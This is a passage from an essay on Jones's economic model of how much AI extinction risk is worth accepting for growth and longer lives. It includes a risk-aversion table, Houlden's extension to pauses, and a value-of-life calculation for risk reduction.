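| Risk aversion | AI brings only growth | AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone justifies very little risk of extinction unless people keep valuing extra money highly as they get richer. With a risk aversion of 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth more than a 2.6% chance of extinction. Longer life justifies more risk because it is the same kind of benefit as not dying, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does.

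One of Jones's results for people who care more about the future seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with a risk aversion of 2), as Bostrom's argument would suggest. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too.

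The contradiction arises because, in Jones's model, people who refuse AI now never get it, so all their descendants miss the longer lives. A temporary halt would only delay this benefit, and generations born after it would still live longer. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be best if safety work can lower the risk, and that his calculation applies once safety work can't lower it further. The levels of risk he finds acceptable are therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a halt of 10 or 20 years.

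Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his program, which had sometimes settled on a good answer instead of the best one. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases where the original results included no pause.

Jones supports spending heavily to reduce even a small risk. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he explains that US government agencies generally value preventing one death at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person. By the same arithmetic, the 0.12-point reduction from working for a halt would be worth $12,000 to each American, and the 0.10-point reduction from pressing one company would be worth $10,000.
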